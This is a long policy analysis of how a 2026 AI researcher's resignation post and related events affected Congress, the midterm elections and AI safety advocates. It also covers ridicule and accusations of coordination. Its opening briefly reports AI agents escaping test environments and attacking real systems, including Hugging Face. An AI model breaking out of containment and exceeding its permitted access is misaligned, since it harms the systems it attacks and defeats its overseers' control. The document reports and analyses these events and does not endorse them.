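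The summer's incidents with escaped agents are the most obvious candidate explanation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking a test of hacking skills. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had also broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations. Coxon's readers had just seen small examples in the news of the loss of control that Leike and Sharma had asked readers to imagine.

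The incidents cannot fully explain the September peak in media attention, because a petition by more than 1,100 AI company employees appeared in the same month as the Hugging Face attack and attracted far less attention. A petition for tools to pace AI development is also harder to retell than the story of a young man who quits his job and says his colleagues expect to kill everyone.

Support from inside Anthropic made it difficult to dismiss Coxon as a lone employee with a grudge. Two current employees publicly agreed with him by the next day, according to the Associated Press, which did not describe them as senior. More senior people then supported him, including Evan Hubinger, who gave his own estimate of the odds. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

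Advocates also drew attention to the resignation. Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Those people, including researchers at non-profits, quickly shared his statements. Some critics have called the resignation a coordinated plot, but advocates' support is a weak explanation for the size of the response, since the same community also had good reason to amplify Leike and Sharma.

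Coxon was responsible for only the first of several newsworthy events that together look like a single peak. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with him. On Monday 14 September, AI stocks fell around the world, and President Trump wrote that the claim that AI would destroy the world was a "hoax".

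### Congress before the recess

Congress already had little time to pass new legislation before the elections. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that the House would sit for one more week before the elections and the Senate for about three. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to a spending bill that has to pass by the end of September, but in 2026 that option was no longer available when Coxon posted. The Rio Times' *What a Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass* (2026) reports that Congress had approved temporary funding a week earlier, on 1 September, to last until 11 December.

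| Date in September | Event | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | News breaks that senators may soon introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill. | Mention |
| 15 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal press leaders for a vote on their own bill. | Mention |
| 16 | Senator Paul blocks Senator Kennedy's "kill switch" bill. | Mention |
| Week of 14 | The House finishes its work and leaves for its recess. | None |
| 25 | The United States announces a dialogue on AI with China. | Summit or voluntary commitment |
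| 29 | Senators Cruz and Klobuchar say their talks are at a standstill. | None |
| 29 | Six technology companies sign a White House accord. | Voluntary commitment |

The most serious effort was in the Senate. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune, both Republicans, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

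According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

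These powers went well beyond the disclosure that California and New York require. But the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A weak federal duty could therefore have left the public less protected than it was under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that by 11 September the negotiators were disagreeing over how far to go.

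Other members wanted faster action. On 15 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the 2023 hearing with Altman, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards. Johnson had already said on television on 13 September that AI legislation could not be rushed.

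On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill would have required every advanced model sold in the United States to have an off-switch under its developer's control. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

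One objection is enough to stop such a request, so the result is almost no evidence of how many senators would have supported the bill. Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. A committee might have held hearings, which would have been more than anything else the Senate achieved on AI that month.

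That morning, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) had described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". Kennedy told its reporters, Everett and Gold, that a wider AI bill would be impossible before the vote and probably afterwards too. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

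On the same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Four days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement, Beijing called the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue.

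### Crediting the post, the incidents or the essay

Every event in the table came after Coxon's post, but most of the proposals behind them were older. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two bipartisan bills that House members introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Two other members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, so Kennedy's idea was not new.

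The post can easily get too much credit, as with Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan for the bill on 3 September, five days before the post appeared. The day after the post, Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce the bill, so a reader of that day's news could reasonably have concluded that Coxon had prompted it.

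Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, one day after the post. The bill would direct a federal standards agency to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents. The post seems unlikely to have prompted it, because the sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as their reason and one day is very little time to draft a bill and find a partner in the other party.

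The cause of the Senate talks is harder to identify. WLRN calls the Cruz–Klobuchar bill "revived", which suggests that a version existed before September. Reuters traced the pressure on Congress both to agents that had hacked outside systems and to warnings from researchers who had left AI companies. It reported on 15 September that alarm grew after Coxon's resignation. The post may have made the talks more urgent, and it probably helped prompt the questions about AI safety that Thune had to answer on 14 September. Amodei's essay had also appeared by then, which gave reporters another reason to ask.

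It is uncertain how much the post influenced the essay. The essay came four days later, and Coxon's reception would have reassured any executive who feared sounding foolish. But the Associated Press reported on 9 September that Anthropic had recently said it was taking action to put safety before speed when the two conflict, so Amodei had not suddenly changed his mind. The post may have affected when he published and how readily his rivals agreed.

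The accord passes the tests better than any of the bills because it was a new agreement about superintelligence. Its provisions on outside scrutiny are closer to Amodei's essay, which asked for independent evaluators inside the companies, than to Coxon's post, which offered no such plan. Trump's statements suggest that the warnings had not persuaded him. Two weeks before he signed, he said that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies. He may have wanted a visible response that made a law look unnecessary. If so, the coverage did lead to the accord, but the accord could also have reduced the pressure for binding measures.

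The timing makes the dialogue with China harder to attribute to the publicity. According to Understanding AI, AI safety was on the agenda by the week before the leaders' meeting, and diplomats on both sides must have worked on it before then. A channel for reporting incidents is also a more direct response to escaped agents than to a resignation. The publicity may have given both leaders a reason to announce something, but China had dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

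### The midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also gained six governorships. AI was a campaign issue, mostly because of data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line against data centres.

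Voters who could decide directly on data centres nearly always restricted them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts 41 local measures, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and says that opponents of data centres won all but two. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that voters passed more than 40 restrictions, so the two sources must have counted differently. Most such restrictions do not address catastrophic risk.

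The effect on candidates was less clear. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make the state a centre of AI development. He later stopped new permits for data centres, but still lost. Reason, a magazine that favours data centres but thinks they mattered in the election, notes that Democrats who featured them in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that opposing data centres no longer set a candidate apart, because nearly everyone opposed them.

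### The exit poll on AI and data centres

The most widely quoted evidence of a mandate on AI policy is an NBC exit poll. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56%. Lau and colleagues say the same finding concerns AI and data centres, and conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers only to "AI data centers". The difference matters because a voter who understood the question as being about AI data centres was not being asked about AI in general.

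Even the broadest wording cannot measure concern about extinction, because the question joins AI with data centres. It would give 56% if all of these voters were angry about their electricity bills and none had thought about extinction. It would also give 56% if 20% were mainly afraid of extinction and 36% were angry about their bills. The poll is therefore consistent with extinction having mattered to none of these voters, all of them, or any number in between.

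Opposition to data centres had some connection to wider concern about AI. CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But the harm they expected was not necessarily extinction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented fears of losing work to AI, energy prices and corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs". He did not list extinction, though as the head of an AI safety group he would have had a strong incentive to mention it if it had been a leading reason for the vote.

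Polls that make people choose between issues give a very different impression. In an NBC poll from October, only 3% of voters said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just before the election, 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as the top issue for their vote, 26% named democratic norms and 13% named immigration (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*, 2026). In the same poll, 42% said that limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue. The share of people who appear to care about data centres can be 3%, 42% or 56%, depending largely on whether they have to choose between issues.

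Surveys about AI more generally show a similar pattern. Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026) describes an October survey by the Pew Research Center in which people named their main concern in their own words. Economic issues came first and government ethics second with 9%, so at most 9% named AI. Half of Americans told Pew that they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but few named AI as their main concern. In a September Emerson poll, AI regulation was among the most important factors in people's votes, but the war with Iran ranked highest. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs also came well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

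None of these polls asked whether fear of extinction had influenced anyone's vote, so they cannot show that it had no effect. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, was one of a few politicians who combined the two issues. He built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Voters could support him for either reason, and he can vote for a pause in Congress whichever it was.

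### The lame-duck session

Republicans keep control of both chambers until noon on 3 January 2027. Until then, members who have lost or are retiring can still vote in the "lame-duck" session. On 30 November, Congress had less than three weeks of scheduled work left and a funding deadline on 11 December. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), quoting Politico, does not include AI safety in its list of unfinished business, which consists of the defence policy bill, the farm bill, nominations, construction permits, college athletics and a ban on share trading by members of Congress.

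By the start of December, Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk from AI. The AI-related measures that had made progress were about other problems. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on energy permits that would also protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. The bill still needed a vote on final passage.

Members of both parties also wanted to use the annual defence bill to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, this effort gained momentum from a November scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and from reports of how many Chinese buyers the Commerce Department had approved. Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The ban would be binding if it passed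 and could slow Chinese AI development, but its supporters wanted to deny technology to a rival, and it would not limit what American companies could build.

An AI safety measure would also have needed to be further along to be attached to the defence bill. The House had passed its version of the bill in July, but the Senate had failed that month to begin debate on its own, and the two chambers still had no agreed text. Chip restrictions already had several written bills and the support of leaders in both parties. The Cruz–Klobuchar negotiators ended September without an agreed bill, so they had nothing comparable to attach.

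The session's one modest development on safety came in November, when more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to help write bills and, when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, to assess the causes and inform Congress's response. A caucus cannot issue rules, so it is far weaker than a new government agency would be. It could still save time after the next incident, because its members will already know whom to contact.

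### Plans for the new Congress

Starting in January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), written as advice to companies, the law firm WilmerHale predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda and that committees will use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test their models before release. Members have also promised to look into the Nvidia scandal, government surveillance and whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hearings are likely because committee chairs can call them without the president's agreement, but these subjects will leave less time for extinction risk.

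Democrats have not settled who should lead the work. In October, Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their own responsibilities. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the leadership election to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

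The most developed proposal is a new version of the FRONTIER Act. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican partner, who had not accepted her changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

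The power to stop development because of a catastrophic risk was already in the July version, before the peak, so neither Coxon nor Amodei can have prompted it. The provisions on self-improvement appear to be new in the November version. Coxon had accused the companies of racing to "self-improving superintelligence", and Kennedy had named the same danger during the debate on his kill switch. But the election had also made Republican votes less necessary in the House, which gave Trahan room for stricter rules generally. The new provisions fit the post in timing and content, but no official has said that it prompted them.

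Trahan's bill would also have to survive a veto. Reuters interpreted Trump's comments on 14 September as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI, and he remains president until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The Democrats have 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, a quarter of all Republicans in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so a bill that Trump was willing to sign would still need four Republicans.

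Those numbers favour proposals with wide support. A law on reporting incidents might win enough votes, or its supporters might attach it to a defence bill that the president wants passed. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would need many Republicans to defy the president over an industry he has promised to protect. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in some of these ideas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

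### Whether the peak missed its window

By Kingdon's account, September 2026 hardly offered a policy window. Officials recognised a problem, but the proposal with the best chance was still under negotiation and the president opposed regulation. The House recess, which was on the public calendar before Coxon resigned, made quick action even less likely. But the recess was not the only obstacle, since the Senate stayed in Washington after the House left and its negotiators still could not agree on a text they could have brought back in November.

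The peak did little to create the policy window that may open in January. Prices, the war with Iran and Trump's unpopularity are enough to explain why Democrats won, and there is no sign in the polls that extinction coverage added many votes. The peak is more likely to influence what the new majority does with its power. Amodei's essay and the agent incidents share that influence, and the evidence is stronger for the incidents because legislators named them as a reason for a bill. Extinction coverage probably made it easier for members of both parties to work openly on loss of control, which could help when Trahan or the new caucus seeks Republican votes. Even then, the chance of passing binding law will be limited while the president can veto it.

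## How mocking coverage affects advocates

After Coxon's post, members of both parties talked openly about losing control of AI, but within days some commentators were calling him a plant. People who warn of extinction have faced similar reactions before. If they lose listeners, allies or nerve as a result, a peak in media attention could leave them weaker when Congress can next act.

Hostile coverage takes several forms, which writers often mix in one article. Ridicule presents a claim, or the people who make it, as laughable without giving a reason to think the claim false. Exposure reports who pays advocates, where they have worked and whom they know. Argued criticism says what is wrong with the claim or the proposed remedy. Advocates can answer an argument or publish a list of donors, but they have no good reply to ridicule.

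### Examples from 2023 to 2026

On 29 March 2023, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for a worldwide end to large AI training runs, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary. The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News told a White House briefing about the article's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed, and she complimented his delivery before saying that the administration was working on AI's risks. Nobody gave a reason to think Yudkowsky was wrong. The ridicule was mild, and some of the laughter was for Doocy's deadpan.

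Politico's reporting in late 2023 mainly exposed funding ties. In October, Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, which distributes much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Readers had good reason to want to know this, but the headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" greatly overstated the facts. In December, Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for another group of fellows in Senate offices, so people worried about extinction were not the only ones funding congressional staff.

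Coverage became more scornful after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. In *The Information*, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the "religion" of the two directors with ties to effective altruism. The ties were real, but calling beliefs a religion suggests that nobody needs to respond to them.

Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were rude about the book. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared reading it to being stuck in a room with annoying students who were trying mushrooms for the first time. The *Atlantic* headlined Adam Becker's review "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", though Becker also argued that talk of doom serves AI companies. Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* made reasoned criticisms throughout and gave legislators far more reason to doubt the book.

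Bode mixed ridicule and argument when he wrote about Coxon. He joked that four months at Anthropic was "barely long enough to get a meaningful bead on the lunch menu", and captioned a photograph "nice hat, dude". He also objected, reasonably, that Coxon had offered no evidence for his forecast and that reporters had not asked for any.

### The claim that Coxon's resignation was staged

Parker Thayer, an investigative journalist, noticed how quickly people in AI safety had shared Coxon's post. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) used his findings to argue that the resignation looked like the launch of a planned campaign. The article said that Coxon had "flounced from his job" and listed AI alongside climate change and Covid as an example of manufactured hysteria.

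A pro-Sacks newsletter, Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, says the *Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive at 7:46 pm Eastern time, 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that staff of three advocacy groups shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. The newsletter also lists grants to two of those groups, Encode AI and the AI Futures Project, from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

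The timeline shows that someone briefed the newspaper in advance, which is common when people want publicity for an announcement. It also suggests that advocates were ready to help or were alerted quickly. Neither is evidence that Coxon was insincere or that Anthropic arranged his departure. David Sacks made a better criticism by asking what Coxon had actually revealed. When *Wired* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon had answered, "No, not yet."

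Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, produced stronger evidence of coordination on 24 September, when it reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), the report relied on an email of 9 September, in which the firm tried to book an interview for him, and on two people with direct knowledge of the arrangement. On the same day, Bret Baier of Fox News had asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon had replied, "Not at all."

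If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was misleading. Coxon told the *Washington Post*, more narrowly, that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, which could still be true. He also acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread the post. SmokingJoe's (2026) repost of the Pirate Wires summary, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, adds that the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with the resignation. This would show that the firm knew beforehand, but it comes from one anonymous source. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

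Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the report does not show that Coxon made up his warnings. It also says that the firm's clients have included Timnit Gebru, who thinks stories about rogue AI let companies avoid responsibility. The firm's client list is therefore a poor guide to what Coxon believes.

Other versions of the accusation rely on Coxon's background and friends. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) describes him as a long-time believer in AI doom who joined the industry and then chose his moment, though Goertzel thinks the belief is sincere. Hindustan Times supports part of this account, reporting that Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. But it also reports that he was not a major figure among safety advocates, and that he stayed in pretraining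 after a friend urged him to leave because the work might be dangerous.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the widest claim, that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, the employees' petition and the resignation in one premeditated effort. Much of its evidence consists of past jobs, donations and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anyone can join. It even counts as evidence a petition organiser's former job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. Such ties make coordination easier but do not show who planned what.

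The *Washington Post* wrote that Coxon's accusers had "little evidence". The blogger Althouse replied in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) that little evidence is still some. She is right about the publicity, because there is now decent evidence that Coxon had help with it, but there is no evidence that he was a plant. He could have avoided much of the damage by telling Baier that friends and a publicist were helping him.

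### Effects on what audiences believe

Most people cannot check an argument about the goals of future AI systems, so they look at how others react. If a press secretary and a room of reporters laugh at the argument, a viewer may conclude that informed people reject it.

Ridicule can lower belief in at least some claims. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó et al., 2016) reports an online experiment with 813 Hungarians. Participants heard a conspiracy theory and then a rational rebuttal, ridicule of the people who believe such theories, or an appeal to sympathise with the theory's targets. A control group heard something unrelated. The rebuttal and the ridicule both reduced belief, but the appeal had no effect. The experiment measured belief soon afterwards, so the effect may not last. Ridicule may also have less effect on belief in AI extinction risk,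 because people who hear jokes about it may also hear that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, is worried. Conspiracy theories seldom have support from Nobel laureates.

Research on protests suggests that unfavorable coverage can also make people think a cause has less public support. Communication scholars use the term "protest paradigm" for news that dwells on protesters' appearance and clashes with police, and neglects what the protesters want. In *Framing Effects of Television News Coverage of Social Protest* (1999), Douglas McLeod and Benjamin Detenber showed each viewer one of three reports about an anarchist protest, which differed in how strongly they supported the established order. Viewers of the more supportive reports were more critical of the protesters, identified with them less and were less inclined to support their right to speak. They also thought the protest had less public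 support.

This finding probably applies best to groups that demonstrate, such as PauseAI, and to the hunger strikers of 2025. It is less relevant to scientists and executives, whom reporters usually treat with respect. No published experiment seems to have compared mocking and respectful reports of the same extinction warning. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about extinction but did not test jokes about such warnings.

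Mockery could also divide belief in extinction risk by party. Althouse complained that the argument over Coxon was becoming a fight between left and right, as climate change had. PJ Media and RedState are conservative outlets, and President Trump called the extinction claim a "hoax". But Bode mocks Coxon from the left, and House members from both parties formed the AI safety caucus in November, two months after the post, so Congress had not divided completely by then.

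### People who share the concern but stay quiet

Ridicule can affect people who only witness it. In *Jeer Pressure* (2000), the psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson showed students videos in which someone made fun of another person, made fun of himself, or told jokes without a target. Students who had watched another person being ridiculed conformed more to other people's apparent opinions and were more afraid of failing than the other students. In a second experiment, students who saw someone else ridiculed were also quicker to recognise words connected with rejection. An AI researcher who watched the 2023 briefing might keep his worries to himself. However, the experiments measured small choices a few minutes later, so they cannot show that ridicule silences anyone for a year.

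*Climate of Silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) found that students who were concerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly thought that others were not concerned. In a second study, students who were told that their peers shared their concern became more willing to talk. Students kept quiet mainly because they expected to look incompetent, and much less because they expected people to dislike them. Fear of looking incompetent could be especially strong among AI researchers and policy staff, whose careers depend on a reputation for good judgement.

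Perceived support for an opinion has, on average, a small effect on whether people voice it. A 2018 review by Jörg Matthes and colleagues covered 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. It found a correlation of about 0.10 between how much support people perceived for their opinion and their willingness to express it, which means perceived support explained about 1% of the variation in willingness. The effect could still matter for AI, because one more insider speaking out can start a peak in media attention.

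American military pilots are a documented example of professionals keeping quiet. In a 2021 report on unidentified aerial phenomena, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described disparagement of people who reported sightings and warned that "reputational risk may keep many observers silent". It added that the stigma had lessened as senior people discussed the subject seriously in public.

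Fear of ridicule may also have kept people at Anthropic quiet. Coxon told his interviewers that he was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss privately. According to Amuse on X, Evan Hubinger endorsed the warning 83 minutes after the post. But Hubinger and the colleagues who followed him also had salaries, shares and workmates to think about before speaking. He spoke before most of the attacks on Coxon appeared, so his example does not show whether those attacks later silenced anyone else.

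### Officials' willingness to meet advocates

Ridicule gives an official a reason to avoid advocates, since an opponent could use a photograph of the official with a "doomer" in an advertisement. News coverage of a group's rich donor gives the official another reason, because meeting the group can look like doing the donor's bidding.

MIRI kept some of its access after the laughter of March 2023. On 6 December, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in the Senate's forum on alignment and doomsday scenarios. Schumer's office was evidently willing to invite the organisation behind the *Time* article, though the forum was private, which may have made the invitation easier.

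Opposition based on ties to effective altruism also failed to stop an appointment. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new American AI safety institute. They feared that his links with the movement would compromise the agency's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him in April.

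Criticism of the field did reach officials, though. In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to the same agency about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from expert criticism. The letter came two months after Politico's report on the fellows, but its complaint was about research standards, so reasoned criticism may have influenced it more than press exposure did.

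A first-hand account from Britain is encouraging for advocates. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 members of the country's parliaments in about half a year. By December, according to the *Guardian*, more than 100 parliamentarians supported the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. But her account covers only people who agreed to meet her. Those who found the subject laughable presumably ignored her email, so she could learn little from them.

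Soares thinks advocates are partly responsible for being dismissed. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he says that listeners take the concern more seriously when the speaker treats it as sensible, and dismiss it when the speaker seems ashamed of it. He bases this partly on conversations with elected officials. His claim is plausible, but officials who agree to talk to him are unusually open to the subject, and they may be polite without being persuaded.

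### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

An advocate who attracts ridicule may make more cautious colleagues look sensible, or may make the whole movement look foolish. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described in the same way, and a second group that was either moderate or radical. When the second group was radical, participants saw the first as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more.

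In the experiments, radical tactics such as property destruction made more moderate groups look better, but a radical agenda did not. MIRI has an extreme demand but pursues it with books and briefings, so the experiments give little reason to think that it has this effect. They are more relevant to Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Studies of real protests have had mixed results. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, so other events that month could have contributed to the rise.

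Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016 while a survey was in progress, so the two researchers could compare people interviewed before and after. Support for 15-M, a largely peaceful protest movement against austerity, was 12 percentage points lower after the riots. Violence may be much more damaging than a road block, and Barcelona residents may have associated the rioters with 15-M as a whole.

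A protest that annoys people can still make them think about its subject. In a German study of 24,535 survey responses, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl found that concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the days after climate protests, some of which involved civil disobedience. They found no group whose concern had fallen. But *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported six experiments in which extreme protest actions reduced support for the movements that used them.

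These results apply only loosely to AI. British people had known Friends of the Earth for half a century, so they could easily tell it from Just Stop Oil. Few voters could name two AI safety groups, and someone who cannot tell the groups apart may blame both for what one does. Officials who work on technology know the groups better, so a radical group is more likely to make a moderate one look reasonable to them. Nobody has tested this with officials, and Yoshua Bengio's distance from PauseAI suggests that he does not rely on this effect.

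### Recruits and donations

Ridicule can put off newcomers who care about their reputation, while existing supporters may give more because they feel threatened. Studies of radical groups usually measure what people say they support, and seldom whether they join or donate. No AI safety group seems to have published daily figures for sign-ups and donations around an episode of ridicule. Figures from the period after Coxon's post would be hard to interpret, because the mockery and the enormous publicity came in the same week.

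There is some direct evidence about large donors. In 2024, Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, withdrew from several small causes associated with effective altruism. Moskovitz explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that such work used up attention and reputation as well as money. He declined to list particular decisions because critics used extra information as "additional attack surface area". Fear of exposure thus made a donor less open, which leaves investigative reporters more to uncover.

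Moskovitz did not abandon AI safety, so concern about reputation may affect which groups get money more than how much is given overall. The fund associated with Tallinn was also still giving two years after Politico's reports. According to Amuse on X, the fund's 2025 recommendations included $516,000 for Encode AI and $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute. A few rich donors who already believe AI could cause extinction are probably hard to dissuade with ridicule, but a group that depends on small donations from the public could be more vulnerable.

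### Advocates' wording and morale

Weiss-Blatt claims in Freethink that advocates have moved from talking about "human extinction" and "superintelligence" to talking about national security and catastrophic "dual-use" technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). She thinks the new language disguises the same proposals. If she is right about the change, ridicule may be one cause. Another is that lobbyists normally choose arguments that suit the people in power, and the administration that took office in 2025 cared about competition with China. MIRI, by contrast, put "everyone dies" in the title of its book.

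The label "effective altruist" seems to have become a burden, even for people close to the movement. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, but she told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it "a bit outdated". Mocking coverage after the OpenAI board crisis was at most part of the reason for any such change, because the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in 2022 had already damaged the movement's reputation.

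Coxon told his interviewers that he is "definitely a doomer" if the word means someone who thinks people will die unless they change course. He rejects the more flattering label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. Accepting an insult can weaken it, but a legislator may still prefer not to be seen with a self-described doomer.

He also found that pleasing one audience can bring ridicule from another. According to Bode, he said on Fox News that Trump could make a good deal with China and agreed with Trump that doomsday scenarios about global warming had been overplayed. He may believe this, and saying it was a sensible way to reach Republican viewers, but Bode used it to argue that he was an unreliable narrator.

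The people whom Obsolete interviewed in late 2025 had not given up, even after hearing White House officials declare them wrong. Coxon answered one attack with "I'm real and these are my real beliefs". But reporters interview people who are still active, so such an article would miss anyone who left the field because relatives kept laughing at them. No survey seems to have looked for these people.

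### Mocked claims that governments later took up

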